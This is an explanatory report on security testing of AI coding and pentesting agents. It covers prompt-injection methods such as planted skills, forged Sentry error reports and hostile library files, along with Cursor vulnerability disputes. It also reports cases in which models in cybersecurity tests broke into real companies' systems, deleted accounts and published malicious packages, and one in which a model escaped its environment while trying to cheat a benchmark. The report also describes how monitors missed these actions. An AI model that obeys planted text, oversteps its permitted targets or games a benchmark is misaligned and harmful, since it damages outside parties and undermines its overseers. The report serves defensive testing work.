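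A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much these success rates depend on how the attacker words the instructions. The researchers tried 20 of the attacks on Cursor with different framing. Two versions that gave the agent less reason to comply succeeded 0 and 1 times out of 20, while two others succeeded 17 and 19 times. Changing the developer's request made little difference. A tester who chose one of the weak versions could have reported that Cursor was almost immune.

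Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with OpenClaw. Of ten malicious skills from its public registry, only one worked with each of three models. VeriGrey then rewrote the skills, using up to 20 runs for each. All ten rewritten skills worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

Fixed attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. One defence on AgentDojo repeats the user's request after every tool result to remind the model of its task. This cut black-box fuzzing's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4% of goals, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A separate detector for planted instructions held VeriGrey to 21.6%, but it also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 85.0% to 50.4%, even with no attack under way.

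### AutoRedClaw

Adaptive testing still needs someone to write the tasks, goals and test environments, which is slow. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write them all. For each case, the model produced an ordinary request, such as comparing two vendors' proposals, along with a harmful goal and the files and working web pages the agent would need.

A program then rejected any case unless the harmful outcome would leave a visible trace, the agent would encounter the planted text while doing the task normally, and the goal was not already met before the agent started. Finally, OpenClaw attempted the task, again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a case qualified if the attack worked. Each successful case cost less than $0.10 to generate.

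The researchers assembled a benchmark of 330 cases. Thirty are standard ones, in which text planted in an email, file or web page is meant to take over the agent during the same session. Codex with GPT-5.4 carried out the attack in seven of these (23.3%), and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in five (16.7%).

Most of the other cases involve files that the agent reloads in later sessions, such as rule files and skills. Codex let planted text into these files in 65.0% of cases, and it acted on text already planted there in 65.0% also. Claude Code's rates were 26.7% and 21.7%. A single-session test would therefore have missed most of Codex's problem.

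### Fake error reports through Sentry

The attack with forged error reports, which Tenet Security published in June 2026, used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Many developers connect it to their agents. A website that uses Sentry contains a DSN, a public key that lets anyone submit reports but not read them. Sentry describes the key as safe to publish, which was largely true when people were the ones reading the reports.

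Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains how an attacker can copy the key from a site's code and use it to submit a fake error report. The report includes a command as the fix, in the same format as Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asks an agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's privileges. In Tenet's demonstration, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the command downloaded and ran a test package that Tenet controlled. Conventional security software had little to detect because the attacker had permission to submit a report, and the agent had permission to read it and run commands.

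Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with exposed keys that would let a stranger send them a fake report, but the attack also needs an agent connected to Sentry and a developer who asks it for help. More than 100 agents, some of them at large companies, acted on Tenet's fake reports, which is better evidence of real danger. Muncaster repeats the 85% success rate without giving the number of attempts or a breakdown by product, but adds that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

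SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and that Sentry added a content filter. The filter should stop close copies of Tenet's report, but it may not stop an attacker who keeps rewriting the text, since other filters have done badly against adaptive attacks.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line these results up and conclude that Claude Code is the safest product and Gemini CLI the most dangerous. The table shows why that would be a mistake:

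| Test | Agent and model | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A similar command ran, in one try | 41.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor, automatic choice of model | A similar command ran, in one try | 66.9–84.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Goal reached at least once in about ten tries | 90% |
| Li and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Harmful result present at the end | 23.3% |
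| Li and colleagues | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful result present at the end | 16.7% |

The 90% for Gemini CLI is a share of goals, not of attempts. If a planted text worked 20% of the time and was tried ten times per test, it would succeed at least once in 89% of tests. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 show this difference within a single test, where the adaptive attacker failed in most attempts but succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

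The choice of attacks matters even more. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed planted instructions in no more than 1% of cases on AgentDojo and another older benchmark. When running OpenClaw, the same two models let planted text into persistent files in 64.7% and 62.0% of AutoRedClaw's cases. Part of the gap exists because AutoRedClaw selects cases in which an attack has already worked on one agent.

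Even the two rates from AutoRedClaw's standard cases do not show which agent resists planted instructions better. The rates differ by only two cases out of 30, and their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 10% to 42% for Codex and 6% to 35% for Claude Code. The agents ran different models, so any real difference could come from the model or from the software around it. Claude Code also completed only 36.7% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 70.0% for Codex. An agent that gives up early may never reach the planted text, so it can look safer without being any better at resisting it.

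### What a clean result means

Now suppose a tester plants instructions 60 times and the agent never obeys. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 1% of the time:

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

The tester would therefore miss this attack more often than not. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, along with the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

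| True success rate | Chance that 60 tries miss it | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

The same calculation can be reversed to find an upper limit on the success rate when all 60 tries fail. Solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of at least one success in 60 tries would be more than 95%. So the tester can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 5%. For any test with no successes, three divided by the number of tries gives roughly the same limit.

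A widely used agent is still dangerous if it obeys planted instructions just under 5% of the time. Establishing that the rate is below 1% instead of 5% takes five times as many runs, which can be expensive. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 50 runs for each set of goals because running Gemini CLI cost so much.

The formula assumes that each try is a fresh draw from the same kind of attack, which is often untrue. A tester might reach 60 tries by running 20 planted texts three times each. If an agent that resists a text once always resists it, the repeats add no information, so the test counts as only 20 tries and the limit rises from 5% to 14%. Sixty clean tries with hostile rule files are also very weak evidence that the agent would resist forged error reports.

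The assumption does not hold for adaptive attackers, because they learn from each failure. SecurityWeek describes a lab test in which Tenet set one AI session to attack another, and each refusal helped the attacker find wording that the target would accept. An adaptive attacker's success rate on the first try is therefore a poor guide to its rate on the fiftieth. When an adaptive search finds no successful attack, the result should be reported with the method used, the number of runs, and how much information the attacker had about the agent.

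A tester should also confirm that the attack could have worked. The agent may never have opened the file that contained the planted text, or it may have tried to obey but failed because a program was missing. AutoRedClaw addresses the first problem by checking that the agent will come across the text. To catch the second, the tester has to read the record of tool calls as well as the final score, as the missed goal in the Gemini CLI trial shows.

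### When to test again

A clean result also applies only to the agent and model that the tester ran. Li and colleagues gave the same 150 cases to several agents running GPT-5.4. OpenClaw let planted text into its persistent files in 64.7% of cases, compared with 9.3% for SeClaw, an agent designed for security. SeClaw also completed about half as many of the ordinary tasks. When the harmful text was already in OpenClaw's files, the agent acted on it in 44.7% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 90.7% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

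Developers do not always know when such a change has happened. Cursor's automatic mode chooses the model, so the model can change even if the developer changes no settings. Connecting a new tool can open a route for planted instructions that no earlier test covered, as Sentry's MCP server did. A developer who turns off approval prompts also removes a safeguard that the tester may have relied on.

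Novee, the company that published the Git hook attack on Cursor, sells an AI pentester for this kind of repeated testing. According to Help Net Security's *Training an AI agent to attack LLM applications like a real adversary*, the agent reads an application's documentation and queries its interfaces to learn how it works, then designs attacks tailored to it. It can combine several steps, such as planting data in one part of an application and then prompting the application's own agent to read it. A tool that sends one hostile message and waits for the answer would miss such an attack. Novee also tests ordinary access rules, such as whether a junior employee can obtain data meant for a manager.

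Novee says it trains the agent on what its researchers find, including a flaw in Cursor, and that customers can have it run automatically whenever their developers change the code. The article contains no success rates, so there is no way to compare the product with VeriGrey or AutoRedClaw.

Running tests with every code change also limits how thorough each test can be, because developers will not wait hours for a result. A quick test of 29 tries per attack would reliably catch attacks that work at least 10% of the time, but it would miss an attack with a 1% success rate about three times out of four. The owner would still need to run a longer test from time to time, especially after a change of model, because the model can change without a code change to trigger the quick test.

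## Findings that vendors do not accept as vulnerabilities

There is less agreement that something went wrong when a product runs a command from a project the developer chose to open than when an agent sends the developer's login keys to a stranger. Cursor and NVD scored the Git hook flaw differently, but both treated it as a flaw. In 2026, Cursor argued that two other findings were largely the user's responsibility and published no advisory for either, although it changed its software in response to both.

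### A program named git.exe

When a developer opens a project, Cursor runs Git to find the repository's top folder. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* reports that on Windows, Cursor's search for the Git program included the project folder. If a stranger had put a program named git.exe at the top level of the project, Cursor ran it with the developer's privileges. Cyber Security News' *Critical Cursor 0-day Vulnerability Enables Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* explains that Windows checked the current folder before the trusted system folders.

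The attack involved no agent or language model, and it required no request from the developer or planted instructions in the project. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, demonstrated the flaw with a copy of the Windows Calculator renamed git.exe. Cursor ran the file repeatedly while the project was open, so several calculators appeared.

Mindgard does not say whether an AI tool helped find the flaw. A tool that tested only Cursor's agent would have missed it. So would any test on macOS or Linux, because the flaw did not affect those systems.

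### Seven months from report to publication

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and reports it by email |
| 15 January 2026 | Cursor's security chief replies that an automatic invitation to its HackerOne programme failed; Mindgard resubmits the report there |
| 16 January | The report comes back closed as informative and out of scope; Mindgard objects, and HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report |
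| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details |
| February to April | Mindgard repeatedly asks for updates and gets no answer from Cursor |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes the details |

On its security page in October 2025, Cursor promised to acknowledge reports within five business days and to publish the results as security advisories. Mindgard waited a month for Cursor's first reply. The 2026 version of the page, *Agent Security*, keeps the five-day promise but no longer mentions advisories.

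Cursor's first public response came from a spokesperson, who told the trade publication Dark Reading that the company was "addressing this", according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. Cursor's longer statement, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, came later. In it, Cursor says that the report fell outside its bug bounty programme, but accepts blame for not telling Mindgard sooner.

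Cursor later fixed the flaw, though the date of the fix is uncertain. Cursor told reporters that it had addressed the problem on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published, but Mindgard still described the flaw as unpatched. Both companies may have been describing what they knew, since Mindgard's last dated test was on 30 April, with version 3.2.16.

In August, Cursor updated its statement to say that the editor now finds Git by its full, checked location and rejects any copy inside the open folder. Cursor advises users to install version 3.13.25 or later. For companies that cannot update yet, Mindgard suggests a Windows policy that blocks copies of Git inside project folders from running.

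The security company VulnCheck, not Cursor, assigned the flaw's CVE number. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) lists only version 3.2.16 as affected and names no fixed version. Mindgard had reported the flaw months before testing that version, so other versions must have had it too. A vulnerability scanner that flags only the listed version would not warn people using the others.

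### A command that ran before the trust prompt

Manifold Security, another security company, reported a different problem on 20 July, this time in Cursor's command-line agent. The agent can work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project's files, to avoid disturbing the files the developer is editing. A new worktree lacks the programs and packages the project needs, so the agent first runs a setup step.

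Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes how this step read a configuration file from the project and passed its contents to the shell before the agent asked whether the developer trusted the project. The command also ran outside the sandbox, even if the developer had turned it on. The file came with an ordinary clone, so an attacker only needed to publish a project and persuade someone to use this feature on it.

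Three days later, Cursor released a build that ran the setup command only after the trust prompt. Six days after that, the report was closed as informative, meaning that it showed no security impact. Cursor's reasons were that the developer had to clone or open a hostile repository and that Manifold had not shown a way around workspace trust. Cursor published no advisory, and its July changelog did not mention the build. When Manifold published its findings on 10 August, the command still ran outside the sandbox once the developer had trusted the project.

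### The vendors' case

Developers usually download code to run it, and someone who runs a stranger's tests or installs a stranger's package has already taken much the same risk. Under what Cursor calls "shared responsibility", customers decide which repositories, prompts and MCP servers to allow, and Cursor supplies controls to manage them, including Workspace Trust. On its security page, Cursor tells developers to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor instead of in Cursor. It also stresses that the git.exe flaw required Windows and a program with exactly that name.

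Asking researchers to show that they bypassed a protection also helps vendors quickly separate broken safeguards from features that work as intended. Editors run project code in many legitimate ways, and without some such requirement, a researcher could report every build task as a flaw. Quick sorting matters when a company has a long queue of reports, and Mindgard itself wonders whether increasingly capable AI models are overloading bug bounty programmes.

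### The researchers' case

Researchers reply that opening a project is different from running it. Developers open unfamiliar code to review a proposed change or investigate a bug. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) also lists job interview exercises and sample applications from new vendors as unfamiliar code that developers open. Manifold argues that the product's purpose is cloning repositories.

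Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* accepts shared responsibility in principle, but argues that it works only if the software shows users the decision they are responsible for. Cursor gave no warning before it ran git.exe. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode breaks the AI features that people use Cursor for. Cursor's November 2026 guide, *Security and Privacy Hardening*, recommends that mode for "truly untrusted trees, not day-to-day repos", so a developer has to guess which projects are hostile before looking at them.

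The severity scores are also evidence that a flaw can be serious even when the user chooses to open the project. VulnCheck counted opening the project as an action by the victim, and the git.exe flaw still scored 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. The need for an exact file name hardly limits the attack either, since the attacker names the file.

Other makers of developer tools had already accepted responsibility for this kind of mistake. Mindgard lists Git LFS, GitPython and several other tools whose developers fixed similar flaws, and notes that Git for Windows avoids searching the current folder for this reason. Cursor's fix also seems to have caused users no inconvenience, because it is hard to think of a project that needs the editor to run the project's own copy of Git.

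The setup command is harder to classify because many projects need one. But Cursor's agent already had a trust prompt, and a command that runs before the prompt runs without the developer's approval. Cursor had also treated a similar problem as a vulnerability in 2025. A file in the same project folder could start an attacker's server when a developer opened the project, and the flaw received a CVE number and a severity score of 8.8.

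Vendors have also classified nearly identical flaws differently. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers eight flaws that Manifold found in seven command-line agents. In each case, Git settings stored with a project could name a command that ran when the agent used Git in the background. OpenAI published three CVE records for this problem in Codex, and the open-source agent goose received one. But an earlier report about Grok Build was closed as informative, according to Hyrax.

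These attacks asked more of the victim than the worktree attack did. An ordinary clone leaves a project's Git settings behind, so the victim had to receive the files another way, such as in a shared archive. OpenAI thus published records for a flaw that was harder to exploit than the one Cursor closed as informative. (Vendors also disputed some of Pillar Security's July 2026 findings on agent sandboxes, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google downgraded two and did not patch them.)

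### Fixes that nobody announces

Mindgard accepts that Cursor may set the rules of its bug bounty programme as it likes. Those rules determine which reports earn money, but a vendor can warn customers about a flaw even if it doesn't pay for the report. People with older versions learn from an advisory that they need to update, which matters most in companies that control when their staff receive updates.

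In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a customer says their security team stopped staff from using Cursor when news of the git.exe flaw broke. The customer then searched for an official statement that the flaw was fixed and found only press reports, which most security reviews would not accept. Cursor replied by confirming the change to how it finds Git and called the criticism of its communication "fair feedback".

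Such flaws are also unlikely to stay secret for long, even if no one discloses them. Hyrax reports that other researchers had already filed five of Manifold's eight findings about Git settings. An attacker could presumably find them too.

### Two promises as test rules

An automated tool can establish what happened in these cases. It can place a harmless program in a project, open the project and record whether the program runs, much as a planted string shows that an agent reached a protected file. But the tool would record the same kind of event if a developer had asked Cursor to run the project's tests. To call the event a flaw, the tester needs a rule about what the product should prevent. Two such promises could read:

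1. Opening rule: after a developer opens a project, nothing supplied by the project runs until the developer says that they trust it.
2. Sandbox rule: while the sandbox is on, no command started by the agent or its setup steps can change files outside the folders that the sandbox allows.

To test the opening rule, the tool opens the project on a clean virtual machine and answers no prompts. It waits several minutes because Cursor ran its Git command repeatedly. If the harmless program runs, it records the time and what started it, and the product fails the test.

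To test the sandbox rule, the tool marks the project as trusted, turns on the sandbox and triggers a command that tries to create one file inside the project and another in a forbidden folder. The first file confirms that the command ran, and the second should not exist if the sandbox works.

Applied to the published accounts, the rules give these results:

| Case | Opening rule | Sandbox rule |
|---|---|---|
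| git.exe in Cursor, before the fix | Broken | Does not apply |
| git.exe in Cursor, after the fix | Kept | Does not apply |
| Worktree setup in Cursor, before 23 July | Broken | Broken |
| Worktree setup in Cursor, as of August | Kept | Broken |
| Git settings in Claude Code 2.1.193 | Broken | Broken |
| PHP setting that an agent changes in a trusted project | Kept | Kept |

The sandbox rule does not apply to git.exe because the editor, not the agent, started the program. Neither rule covers the PHP attack from the IDEsaster research, because the agent only edits a file in that attack. Catching it would require a third rule about files the agent has changed, along the lines Cohen and colleagues suggest.

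A broken rule settles a dispute over whether a finding is a vulnerability only if the vendor promised to enforce that rule. Cursor did not promise that its editor, with default settings, would keep a newly opened project from running anything. The developers of Zed, a rival editor, do make a promise of this kind. Zed starts every project in a restricted mode and waits for the user's confirmation before running the project's untrusted actions. Snowflake's *Security* page for its CoCo Desktop agent lists each trust boundary and what it blocks. A tester could turn either vendor's documentation into checks that leave little room for argument.

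Cursor's documents support the sandbox rule better. The November guide lists sandboxing among the deterministic controls, which it calls "hard boundaries on what agents can do". A setup command that ignores the sandbox contradicts this, although Cursor published the guide after Manifold's report. By contrast, Cursor says that .cursorignore, a list of files to keep from the AI, "is not a security boundary", so a report that an agent read one of those files would not show that Cursor had broken a promise.

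Vendors could avoid every dispute over whether a finding is a vulnerability by making no security promises, so customers also need their own security requirements. A company that reviews strangers' code every day can require the opening rule and reject any editor that breaks it, even if the vendor does not consider the result a vulnerability. The test report should then state whether the product broke the vendor's promise or only the customer's requirement.

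Cursor recommended Workspace Trust as protection against hostile projects, but Mindgard objected that Cursor had not publicly shown that the setting would stop git.exe from running. Neither company published a test of the vulnerable version with Workspace Trust turned on. Cyber Security News describes a test of Trae, another AI editor, which kept looking for git.exe in an untrusted folder with Workspace Trust on. That search does not show that git.exe would run, so it is still unknown whether the setting would block it in Cursor.

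Such tests should need only a few runs per configuration because their results don't depend on a model's choices, whereas detecting a planted instruction that works 1% of the time takes hundreds of runs. Trust and the sandbox can each be on or off, which makes four configurations, or 12 across Windows, macOS and Linux, and a vendor could test all 12 before every release. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running a Git command before the developer had answered the trust prompt, but Manifold found the same startup behaviour in a version from June 2026. A routine test of the opening rule would probably have caught it.

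## Security agents that were hijacked or left their test targets

An agent that looks for security flaws has to read code from strangers. It usually also needs permission to run commands, because that is often the only way to confirm a suspected flaw. It therefore has the same weaknesses as the coding agents it tests. In 2026, researchers showed that hostile files could hijack such an agent. That year, four AI companies also disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, with no attacker steering them.

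### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published a demonstration called Friendly Fire, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. They added hostile files to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up map coordinates, then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the copy's security.

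The tests covered four versions of Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and one version of Codex running GPT-5.5. Each was a stock installation with its autonomous mode switched on, according to The Hacker News (2026). In these modes, a second model reviews commands in place of the user.

The added files included a harmful program and material that made the program look like part of the library's own security checks. Nothing in the files openly told the agents to attack anyone. The agents inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it as part of the review, without asking the user. VeriGrey's context bridging works in the same way. Blunter instructions are less effective. When the maintainer of a Java testing tool planted an instruction to delete code, Claude Code detected it and stopped.

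In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. Khlaaf and Milanov wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes.

The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no count of attempts or failures, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. They used one library and stopped once their program had run, without trying to escape from a sandbox, gain greater privileges or reach other machines.

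The finding fell outside the disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute told both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but does not report a reply from either.

Khlaaf and Milanov conclude that no AI agent should read untrusted material while it can run code of its choice or reach critical systems. That would rule out most AI penetration testing of other people's software. They reject sandboxes as an answer because sandboxes have flaws too, and they cite two in Claude Code's sandbox. But an attacker who hijacked a sandboxed agent would need a second flaw to do much damage, and a reviewer can add barriers that do not depend on the agent's sandbox.

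### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A second search in August found a fourth incident, from January.

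All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. In its prompt, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in the exercises could reach the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

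| Model | How it came to attack outsiders | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by mistake, then explored the network | Took over an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account |
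| Claude Mythos 5 | Got online with credentials it found in the exercise, then published a harmful software package | The package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database |
| Unnamed research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script |

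Mythos 5 had the most evidence that its surroundings were real. It spent most of the session trying to get an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so that it could publish its package there. It searched for email addresses, a phone number and money to pay for one. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's bot protection suggested it was on the real internet, where publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this possibility, partly because it did not recognise the site's security certificates and partly because the date was 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

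Anthropic examined this reasoning in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's own text had clearly described the systems as real at about 1% of its steps.

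The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's output identified the internet as real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. It stopped using that route only when told explicitly that the server was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated one.

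Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban in the user's instructions cut it to zero.

The research model's behaviour was partly excusable. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and found mixed evidence, since some replies arrived implausibly fast. But it interpreted that evidence in a way that suited its task more than separate copies of the model did. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, which Anthropic's first report presented as an encouraging sign. When researchers replayed that moment, however, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases, so its original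 decision to stop may have been luck.

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up after it cut off its target, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried seven more times during the session. Its reasoning contained no questions about whether it had permission to attack the machines it found.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had arguably been reasonable to think everything was simulated. It withdrew that view in September and now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also says it should not have relied on the models' own statements as proof of what they believed.

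Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records for a separate investigation.

### An open door and what went through it

Irregular's error also affected other companies' tests. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Meta's model Muse Spark exploited a flaw in an outside company's systems, and that Irregular called the cause "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. A fictional company had again shared its name with a real one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials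 from a public repository in the other two. According to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real, and reportedly took no information.

The configuration error explains how these models got online, but not why some of them continued after seeing signs that their targets were real. Two other incidents involved no such error. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agent, by contrast, escaped through a previously unknown flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

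Anthropic's replays give better evidence about behaviour because they put several models in the same situation. In replays of the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, it held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always held back. But in replays of the moment when the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, so a model that behaves well in one exercise may behave badly in another.

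Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the testing software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also did harm only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated.

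Some setup errors besides the open connection also made bad behaviour more likely. The prompt's false claim gave the models a reason to distrust what they saw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", since an instruction still holds if the network is open. Testers should also name the permitted targets and confirm that the task is solvable. It also helps to give the model a way to quit. When researchers offered the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command within four turns of losing its target in every replay.

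### Confining an AI pentester

Better instructions still depend on the model to follow them, so a tester also needs limits that hold if it does not. The table shows which measures would probably have helped, judging from the published accounts:

| Case | Network limits | Disposable machine | Narrow credentials | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly Fire | Limit theft | Protects the reviewer's own files | Limit theft | Failed |
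| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prevent the attack | No help | No help | Probably helps |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Prevent the attack | No help | Might help | Probably helps |
| Research model | Prevent the attack | No help | No help | Probably fails |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Prevent the attack | No help | No help | Untested |
| Muse Spark and Gemini | Prevent the attack | No help | No help | Untested |

A firewall outside the agent's machine should block every connection the test doesn't need. For a simulated exercise, Anthropic allows only the connection to the model itself and wants testers to verify this before each evaluation. These limits must also cover the target machines, because the research model reached the internet through them.

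A test of a live product needs a list of permitted targets instead. The list should give exact network addresses that the owner has confirmed, since a company's name misled both Opus 4.7 and Gemini. When drawing it up, the owner also has to decide beforehand whether to allow steps such as Wiz's login to Snowflake's internal Jira.

OpenAI's case shows that a barrier can itself be flawed. Anthropic recommends that testers first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

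A reviewer can create a virtual machine for one job and delete it afterwards. The harmful program in Friendly Fire would then have had access to little except the library it came with. This protects the reviewer's computer, but a hijacked agent can still report that the library is safe or attack outside companies over the network. The machines also must not be shut down too early. The research model went looking for other targets after an automatic 24-hour limit shut down the one it had.

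The agent should hold only credentials made for the test, with no access to anything else. The model's API key can stay outside the agent's machine, where a relay adds it to each request. In Friendly Fire, these limits would have left an attacker little to steal. They help less when an agent finds credentials for itself, as Gemini did. Mythos 5, however, reached the internet through credentials left inside the exercise, so more careful preparation might have contained it.

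While a test runs, a person or program has to read the logs of every command and connection and be able to end the test, because logs alone would not have stopped any of these attacks. Anthropic had the records of its January incident for about seven months before anyone found the incident, and the two affected organisations it had contacted by the time of its first report had noticed nothing. The logs should also be kept on a different machine, where a hijacked agent cannot change them.

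*Introducing the Hackian* (Baptista, 2025) describes three layers of protection that Ethiack uses for Hackian, the AI pentester that found the OpenClaw flaw. The prompt defines what is acceptable, fixed rules block forbidden actions, and a separate agent checks whether each action Hackian attempts fits its goals. Baptista, Ethiack's technology chief, says these layers cut the chance of destructive actions to nearly zero, but gives no test results. Ethiack's staff used to watch Hackian around the clock, but now they let it run alone and read the records afterwards.

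Anthropic found that a reminder of the permitted targets made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Instructions given at the start of a session lasting many hours may therefore lose their effect. Fixed rules don't weaken over a session, and a rule that checked each destination against a list of permitted addresses would have blocked the attacks on real companies.

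The separate agent is less reliable. Anthropic tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on the records of three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that attack looked much like an ordinary exercise. In Friendly Fire, the same kind of classifier let the harmful program through.

A checking agent's judgments also depend on what it reads. Another of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, which included repeated claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A checking agent should therefore judge another agent by its commands and their results, and get the list of permitted targets from the tester rather than from that agent.
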